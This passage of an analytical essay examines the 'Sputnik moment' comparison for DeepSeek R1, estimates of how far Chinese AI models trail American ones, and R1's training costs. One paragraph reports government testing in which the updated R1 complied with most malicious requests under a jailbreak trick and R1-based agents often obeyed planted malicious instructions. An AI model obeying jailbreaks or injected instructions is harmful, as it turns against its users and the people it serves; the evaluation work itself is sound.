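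The proposals closest to a 1958 programme came from Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research organisation, who testified beside Thierer at the House hearing of 8 April 2025. Fist (2025) asked for federal prizes for open American models and for a research effort, as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, to find out how AI models work internally. The rules he wanted to remove were the environmental permitting requirements that delay power plants and data centres, and these requirements have little in common with the Biden order.

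### How alike the two events were

Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, whereas R1 matched a kind of model that OpenAI had already released to the public. Fist called the comparison "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading", partly because Sputnik was a dramatic leap in capability, while DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024. Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reported that Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, preferred to call R1 "a Buran moment", after the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle. But nobody had given away such a strong reasoning model before, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price to use it.

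Critics who make this point tend to accept that the Soviets leapt ahead in 1957, but historians are more skeptical. Launius writes that the launch created "an illusion of a technological gap". The Eisenhower administration protested that the United States could have reached space first but had put its effort elsewhere, mainly into missiles. Many Americans took the satellite as proof that the Soviets had long-range nuclear missiles ready for use. According to NASA, they were mistaken, because the Soviets only ever deployed four of these missiles and soon withdrew them. The Soviets did have a real advantage in lifting power, with a second satellite that weighed 1,120 pounds to Explorer 1's 30, but R1 had no comparable advantage in ability over o1.

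The two programmes also differed in how much outsiders could learn from them. The Soviet government hid the identity of Sergei Korolev, its chief rocket designer, until after his death in 1966, and American engineers could not examine Sputnik's rocket. DeepSeek let them download R1 and borrow what was useful, which made any lead it had easier to erase than if it had kept the model secret. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts expected Western companies to borrow from R1 and apply more computing power than DeepSeek had.

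Sputnik and R1 both came as surprises despite public information about the work behind them. Both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and days before Sputnik's launch a Soviet scientist told a conference in Washington that his country was "on the eve" of doing so. DeepSeek's papers were public and its use of American chips was known, Fist told the committee, "and yet its impact caught Washington off guard". He concluded that the government needed its own team of experts to assess foreign models before they made headlines. This seems to be the most practical lesson anyone drew from the comparison, and it would not require adding or removing rules for American developers.

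Fist's other objection was that the Soviets had built Sputnik with their own technology, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and on methods that American researchers had pioneered. The Soviets were not entirely self-sufficient, since Korolev had studied the remains of Germany's wartime rocket programme, whose leading engineers the Americans had hired. But McDougall, in *The Genesis of Sputnik*, judged that the German V-2 rocket contained few theoretical breakthroughs that Soviet designers did not already know, so the contrast largely holds. It does not justify dismissing DeepSeek's engineering. Witnesses at the April hearing warned against treating Chinese progress as mere imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025).

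Roberts found "few meaningful parallels" between the two events. He thought a true Sputnik moment would mean that China had overtaken the United States, and he saw two ways this might happen. Chinese companies might adopt cheap AI throughout the economy faster than American ones, slowly creating a productivity gap. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies relied entirely on larger language models. Safety reporting by American laboratories would have little influence on either outcome.

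### The shock to complacency

Defenders of the comparison can concede most of this. To them, Sputnik mattered because it ended a comfortable assumption, and R1 did the same. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* pointed to the common belief that American companies were two to three years ahead of Chinese ones. Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, said that American confidence in a lasting lead now looked like hubris. He thought R1 was in some ways the bigger event, because few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, while DeepSeek was a private company succeeding in the most important technology of the future.

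Eisenhower's experience gives this reply some support. Five days after the launch, he told reporters that the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air". He had good technical reasons to be calm, and he saw an advantage in Sputnik because it set a precedent for flying satellites over other countries. But the public concluded that he was out of touch. According to a historical study published by NASA, his greatest error in the crisis was failing to appreciate the psychological side of the launch. Someone who responds to the alarm over R1 only by listing the ways it depended on American technology could make the same error.

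But if the shock is what counts, the comparison gives reason to expect a reaction without showing which reaction would be wise. After Sputnik, the United States funded research and teaching that were worth having whatever the Soviets did. It also came to believe in a "missile gap" that did not exist, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing it, promising 1,000 new missiles, far more than the Soviets had. Repealing AI rules could resemble either reaction. Deciding which requires knowing what burdens the rules impose and what they protect against, and a strong public reaction to R1 is not evidence of either.

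The shock also faded faster than in 1957. A year after R1's release, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called it "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*, though he still thought it had been something of a wake-up call.

### Competition and the direction of investment

Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, drew a lesson almost opposite to Andreessen's. In a New York Times essay, she argued that the dominant American technology companies had long asked the government to shield them from competition so that the country could stay ahead, and that DeepSeek had now challenged them "on the cheap". As a warning, she cited Boeing, whose culture and safety suffered after the government treated it as a national champion and let it absorb its last American rival in 1997. By contrast, she credited the competition cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft with helping to make Silicon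 Valley possible.

Despite their different politics, Khan and Rampell both complained that the biggest companies were using the government to protect themselves, though Khan wanted the government to do more about it and Rampell wanted it to do less.

Khan's use of R1 has the same weakness as Sacks's, except that she blames monopoly where he blames regulation. Brookings, a Washington research institute, supported her by noting that the breakthroughs of DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic all came from start-ups. That is a good reason to protect start-ups, but two of the three are American, and one of those developed reasoning models before DeepSeek did, so the US market was evidently not too concentrated for a start-up to develop them. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Khan that breaking up large companies would stifle their AI work, and that forcing them to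 share resources with rivals would reward copying over fundamental research.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, focused more on what American companies had chosen to build. In a column carried by the Taipei Times (2025), he described an industry prone to "groupthink", with every leading company spending heavily on larger models and more data. DeepSeek had combined known methods more effectively, which showed how much the Americans had neglected cheaper approaches. He suspected that they were also missing chances to develop AI that helps workers and users, which he calls a "pro-human direction". He did not think one company's success could establish that China's political system was now better at innovation.

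Acemoglu's explanation conflicts with the claim that regulation was to blame. If American companies overlooked cheaper methods because they all believed in scale, the mistake was their own, and repealing the Biden order would not have changed their minds. He probably exaggerated how much they overlooked. By his own account, the basic methods came from the United States, and OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to make o1. His criticism works better as a complaint about cost, because American companies with plenty of money and chips had less reason than DeepSeek to economise on either.

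## How far R1 was behind the best American models

People who drew a policy lesson from R1 assumed that it had almost caught up with the best American models. In 2025, well-informed people gave estimates of the remaining lag that ranged from three to ten months. They largely agreed on how good DeepSeek's models were, but they measured different models and counted from different dates.

### R1 beside o1

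The *DeepSeek-R1* paper compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. The scores below are percentages, except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | What it asks for | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
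| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code edits in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and far behind at recalling facts. OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China, so DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself. A gap of a point or two may therefore mean nothing. Another American model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above both R1 and o1. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or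 a calculator.

DeepSeek had less control over Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model in the rankings adjusted for answer style. Premise 1 of the argument, that R1 was close to the frontier, was therefore true when R1 is compared with the models the public could use.

R1 was further behind the best American models if unreleased ones are counted. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025.

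### Counting the months

The lag is the time between when an American model of a given ability appears and when a Chinese model matches it. The simplest way to measure it is by release dates. R1 came out 34 days after the version of o1 in the table. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first, weaker o1 models, gives a little over four months. That is too long, because R1 was clearly better than one of those models, o1-mini, which scored 63.6 on AIME 2024.

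Release dates also depend on when a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's staff were using its Mythos Preview model by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from the end of training avoids this problem, but outsiders rarely know when training ended.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew when his own company's models were trained. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. He concluded that V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older". Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 that December, so the gap by release date is six months.

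*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet Amodei praised for its coding was the updated version from October 2024. If so, he combined the age of the earlier version with the strength of the later one. In DeepSeek's own results, V3 was well ahead of the October version on MATH-500 (90.2 to 78.3) and well behind it on SWE-bench Verified (42.0 to 50.8). Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, so his estimate was hardly neutral. Still, he explained how he arrived at it and applied it only to V3. He gave no figure in months for R1, which in his view "essentially replicates" o1.

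The research group Epoch AI uses benchmark trends instead. It combines many tests into one index, takes the best Chinese model on each day, and finds the last leading American model that scored no more than a point higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023.

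R1 scored 139.3 on this index. In Epoch AI's data on the American frontier, o1-mini scored 136.6 and the December o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI counts from the weaker model, which gives a lag of just over four months, while counting from the stronger one gives 34 days. R1's score was a little under halfway between theirs, which suggests a lag of about three months. The scores come from different editions of the index and are uncertain by about two points, so this estimate is rough.

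Sacks's estimate of three to six months fits this calculation. Fist's estimate of about eight months describes V3 better than R1. The distinction matters to the argument about regulation because R1 was one to four months behind the first models of a new type, but DeepSeek was six to ten months behind in the older and more expensive skill of training a base model.

### The crossover point

Amodei attributed the difference to how much companies had already spent on each stage of training. They had spent years scaling up the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and by 2024 that stage cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The second stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, was new, and nobody had spent much on it yet. Raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains".

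If every tenfold increase in spending on this second stage adds the same amount of ability, going from $100,000 to $1 million improves a model as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion. The first step costs an extra $900,000, which any serious developer can afford, and the second costs an extra $900 million. While spending is still low, a company with a good base model can therefore match the leader within months, because the leader has not had time to outspend it. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as spending rose.

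This explains a short lag in January 2025 without referring to American rules. OpenAI had found a method that was cheap at first, and DeepSeek had a base model strong enough to use it with. The explanation also led to a testable prediction.

The prediction did fairly well. By the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored about a point higher than o3 in a later edition of the index, but it came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement. However, the lag returned to four months in July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 and passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that March. Chinese developers then made almost no progress on the index for the rest of the year, and by December the lag was about nine months. The lag grows by a month every month between Chinese advances,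 so an estimate made on the day of an impressive Chinese release will be unusually small.

### What the US government measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared R1, its May 2025 update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every one. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but CAISI did not estimate how many months behind it was.

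Some of the worst results concerned security rather than ability. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on R1 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. A company can fall behind on such protections because it spent little effort on them, so these results are weak evidence of how soon it could match an American model's abilities.

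CAISI (2026) did give a lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested that April: about eight months. To combine different tests, it borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty. CAISI chose the values that best fitted all the results, then put ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

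DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with American models about two months old. CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 74% | 81% |
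| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

V4 did well on familiar public tests and much worse on the two that developers could not have practised on. That gap and the fact that CAISI settled on its tests before seeing the results are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure over DeepSeek's. Other figures would also be reasonable, because CAISI gave cybersecurity and abstract puzzles a fifth of the weight each, and a customer who wanted help with mathematics would hardly notice the difference between V4 and the best American models.

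In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the alarm of January 2025 returned. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, in Arena's ranking for building the visible parts of websites, which is based on users' votes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

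In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far K3 was behind the best American models on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an estimate of its Epoch AI score. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 was good at. The Epoch AI index includes difficult mathematics, where K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Epoch AI estimate was preliminary and rested on only a few tests, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz came to a similar view in *On Kimi K3*, putting K3 at least four months behind and most likely six.

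British and American government testers found a wider gap in hacking skills, the only area they examined. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

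Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in test scores between Chinese and American models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. In late November, however, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

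A model can be many months behind and still score almost as well as the leader, because scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for every leading model. Converting a score gap into months is uncertain even on a single index. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. But it also found that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months.

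### The lag and American policy

| Date | Chinese model | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 7 to 10 | Amodei, from training dates |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 1 to 4 | Epoch AI's scores |
| July 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 | 4 | Epoch AI's scores |
| December 2025 | Best available | 9 | Epoch AI's scores |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
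| June 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 1 to 2, or 4 to 5 | scaling01, on two indexes |

The lag shrank a great deal between May 2024 and January 2025, while the Biden order was in force. Since then it has moved up and down, mostly between four and nine months, with no clear trend. It was back to four months in July 2025, half a year after Trump revoked the order, but had lengthened by the end of the year, and it shortened again in the first half of 2026. Someone who agreed with Sacks could take the early decline and the longer lag at the end of 2025 as confirmation that the order had been holding American companies back, but the July 2025 lag and the 2026 decline don't fit that explanation.

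The deeper difficulty is that the lag depends on two speeds. If American models gain $a$ points a year and Chinese models gain $c$, both steadily, then the lag $L$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 1 - \frac{c}{a}$$

If Chinese and American developers both improve by 14 points a year, the lag stays the same. If the Chinese speed up to 21, it shrinks by six months every year. It shrinks just as fast if the Chinese stay at 14 and the Americans slow to 9.3. American rules could be at fault only if the Americans slowed, but both cases produce the same series of lags, so the lags can't show which one happened.

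The pace of American progress is more informative on its own. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The faster progress thus began with o1, four months before Trump revoked the Biden order, and the rate did not visibly change after the revocation. The order is therefore unlikely to have slowed progress much, though it could have delayed each model by two or three weeks without the delay showing up on the index.

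All of these measurements also rely on public releases, which rules can affect without affecting research. The analyst scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models while the law on releasing them was uncertain. Such delays shorten the measured lag even if American researchers work as fast as before, so measuring the harm a rule does requires knowing when companies finished particular models and when they could release them.

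## What R1 cost to train

In January 2025 commentators widely reported that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure was DeepSeek's estimate for V3, the base model. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September. The argument against AI rules depends on these numbers for premise 2, which is that R1 was cheap to make and that money and advanced chips therefore do not protect the American lead.

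### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is short. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. The training text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 on the last stage, which turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. It priced the total at $2 an hour:

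$$(180{,}000 \times 14.8 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = 2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it did not actually pay this rent, and at $4 an hour the same run would have come to $11.2 million. DeepSeek said the total also excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to measure how much it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips.

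A less obvious omission is likely the training of an early R1-type model, whose outputs were used in V3's last stage. The 5,000 chip-hours for that stage are probably far too few to have covered that model's training as well.

### The reinforcement learning stage

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In a table in the supplement, DeepSeek gave the cost of R1's own training for the first time, again assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The table also includes V3.

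| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, the experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The three stages after V3 together cost $294,000, about 5 percent of the total. DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster it had used for V3, to train R1-Zero for 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours. It had first tried the method on a smaller model with older chips, but the table does not include those trials.

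The new figure caused more confusion. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, reported it alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That compares the last 5 percent of DeepSeek's training with the whole of OpenAI's. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made a better comparison by adding the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, and still found the total well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

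Before DeepSeek published the number, Epoch AI had made a higher estimate of about $1 million for the R1 stage, assuming that the model wrote 64 answers to each question when it actually wrote 16. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had deliberately left computing figures out of the January paper because they would show that it had more chips than people believed. If the later figures are right, the R1 stage needed only a small part of the chips DeepSeek had already described. Those figures are at least in a normal range, since the Chinese company MiniMax reported spending $530,000 on the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, which used 512 H800 chips for three weeks, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

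### Whether the V3 figure is believable

Several researchers doubted that such a good model could have cost so little. Epoch AI checked whether DeepSeek's cluster could have done the work in the reported time. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. Running at full speed for the 55 days of training, 2,048 H800s could have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, more than four times what V3 needed. DeepSeek's chips therefore did useful arithmetic at about 23 percent of their top speed, which is unremarkable. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

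The likely answer is traffic between chips. V3 sends each token to several of its specialised sub-networks, most of which sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens out to the sub-networks over the cluster's slower connections would alone have taken more than 11 days, and that all such transfers together could easily have taken longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having the chips calculate while data was in transit, and by tuning the system so that a token's sub-networks tended to be close together.

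*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked V3's reported chip-hours another way, using general formulas for training language models. It assumed 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule, instead of using DeepSeek's own token count. That gave 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

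Neither check proves how much text DeepSeek used. Epoch AI accepted the company's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, and the second check shows only that this figure is close to what the rule recommends. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published them, but Amodei pointed out that outsiders cannot verify the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many, the chips would have had to run at about 45 percent of their top speed, and the cost would have been about $11 million, still cheap by American standards. The policy argument therefore depends little on whether DeepSeek told the truth about V3.

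Peer review was more useful for assessing DeepSeek's methods than its reported costs. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the Nature paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. Reviewers cannot, however, rerun V3's training to check how many chip-hours it takes.

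### What DeepSeek spent as a company

On 31 January 2025 SemiAnalysis published much larger figures. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800, and shared them with its parent, High-Flyer. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

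These numbers are much less certain than the $5.576 million. They come from SemiAnalysis's proprietary model of the chip market, and the public part of the report contains no invoices or shipping records that a reader could check. SemiAnalysis wrote "we believe" about the chips. It counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the more powerful H100s, which leaves some 30,000 of the 50,000 unexplained. The rest are presumably H20s, a weaker model made for China, but the report also mentions H20s on order and does not make clear whether the total includes them. Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000, but he was relying on SemiAnalysis, so this does not confirm its count. He warned that "we can't be certain it is true" and guessed that such chips would cost about $1 billion.

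Patel and colleagues were most confident that DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history was "well higher than $500M". CNBC's report, which NBC New York carried as *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025), quoted this correctly, but the headline presented the minimum as a maximum.

Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* attributed a server cost of $1.3 billion to SemiAnalysis and said much of it went on running the clusters. SemiAnalysis's report gives $1.6 billion for servers and lists the operating cost separately, so $1.6 billion is the figure to use. The newspaper may have used an earlier version of the report. Its larger mistake was to present the cost of a whole fleet of servers as the cost of training one model.

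SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure "wrong", but explained that it covers only the final training run, which is one of many costs. That figure is roughly what it would cost to repeat the run once you know exactly what to do. The server estimate reflects the cost of running a company that can work out what to do, and it also covers High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's app. SemiAnalysis wrote that one of V3's main memory-saving techniques took a team several months to develop, and a company that only wanted to repeat the run would not have to pay for that work.

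The figures are compatible. Fifty thousand chips running all year provide 438 million chip-hours, and V3's final run used 2.8 million, less than 1 percent of that.

### Comparing like with like

The widespread claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions compared the cost of training one model with the companies' total spending. Amodei objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model closest to V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic had raised billions, but it also needed that money for experiments, staff and running its service.

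| What the money bought | DeepSeek | An American company |
|---|---|---|
| The final training of one model | V3: $5.6 million | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a few tens of millions |
| Equipment for the company | Servers, over several years: about $1.6 billion | Alphabet, planned for 2025 alone: $75 billion |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. That is a real saving, but far smaller than the several-hundredfold difference headlines implied. Dividing Alphabet's budget by the cost of V3's final run gives a meaningless ratio of more than 13,000.

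Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories, since 50,000 chips would be within a factor of two or three of what the major ones had. The comparison may have been fair for Anthropic, but it fits poorly with the spending plans that Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported for Alphabet in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, even excluding the share for search and cloud computing. DeepSeek was well equipped but had a small fraction of the largest American companies' resources.

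R1's low price added to the confusion about its training cost. A low price may reflect cheap training, but it can also mean that the seller has chosen to forgo profit for now. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's high profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell close to cost. Patel and colleagues noted that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, and that hardly anyone had noticed.

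### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, as researchers find better methods. V3 would therefore have cost less than an older American model even if DeepSeek's engineers had been no better than anyone else's. Amodei proposed a way to allow for this. If costs fall by a factor of $g$ each year, and the newer model appears $t$ years later and is worse by an amount equivalent to a factor of $d$ in spending, its expected cost is

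$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{g^{\,t} \times d}$$

Amodei guessed that $g$, the factor by which training costs fall each year, was about 4. He took V3 to be a year newer than the best American models and about twofold worse, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. On those figures, a normal model of V3's quality should have cost an eighth (4 × 2) as much as its American predecessors. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the expected cost was $3.8 million, and V3 was slightly more expensive than the trend predicted. V3 would have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

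The reasoning is sound, but two of the inputs favour his conclusion. Elsewhere in the same essay, he put the gap between the two models at seven to ten months, which is less than a year. The twofold handicap was a guess by the head of a competing company.

An independent estimate of the trend appeared in December 2025, when Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They wrote a model's ability $C$ as

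$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is its training compute, $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168. They then found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

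$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Replacing 4 with 6 in Amodei's one-year test raises the predicted saving from eightfold to twelvefold. The table shows what V3 should have cost under each assumption, using $30 million as an illustrative training cost for Sonnet. Ho and colleagues measured operations, so the rows based on their estimates assume a constant price per operation.

| Yearly fall | Gap between models | Expected cost if V3 was twofold worse | Expected cost if V3 was as good |
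|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Amodei) | 12 months | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 7 to 10 months | $4.7 to 6.7 million | $9.4 to 13.4 million |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 12 months | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 7 to 10 months | $3.4 to 5.3 million | $6.7 to 10.5 million |

V3's $5.6 million is in the middle of this range. DeepSeek paid between a little under half and about twice the expected amount.

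Much depends on the handicap. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a twofold difference in compute is worth 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points. The June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97, a larger difference of 0.16. Whether V3 was twofold worse than "Sonnet" may therefore depend on which version Amodei had in mind, an ambiguity that also affected his estimate of the lag. The yearly rate of improvement is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because $k$ differed across the three families of models they used. Their central estimate was ninefold among the models with the most efficient methods at each date.

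V3 looks exceptional next to a different American model, Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama, 11 times as many as V3 took, for comparable or worse performance. Meta also had H100s, which calculate as fast as H800s and exchange data faster. Llama came out in July 2024, five months before V3. At sixfold a year, the cost should have fallen by a factor of about two in that time, and even at the fiftyfold rate it would have fallen by a factor of only about five.

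Most of this difference comes from a design choice. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and V3 uses 37 billion, again a ratio of 11. DeepSeek's design is more complicated than Meta's but needs less computation, and other companies had pioneered it. V3 is a very good piece of engineering, but the comparison shows only that DeepSeek was well ahead of Meta in efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American laboratories in efficiency by about six months.

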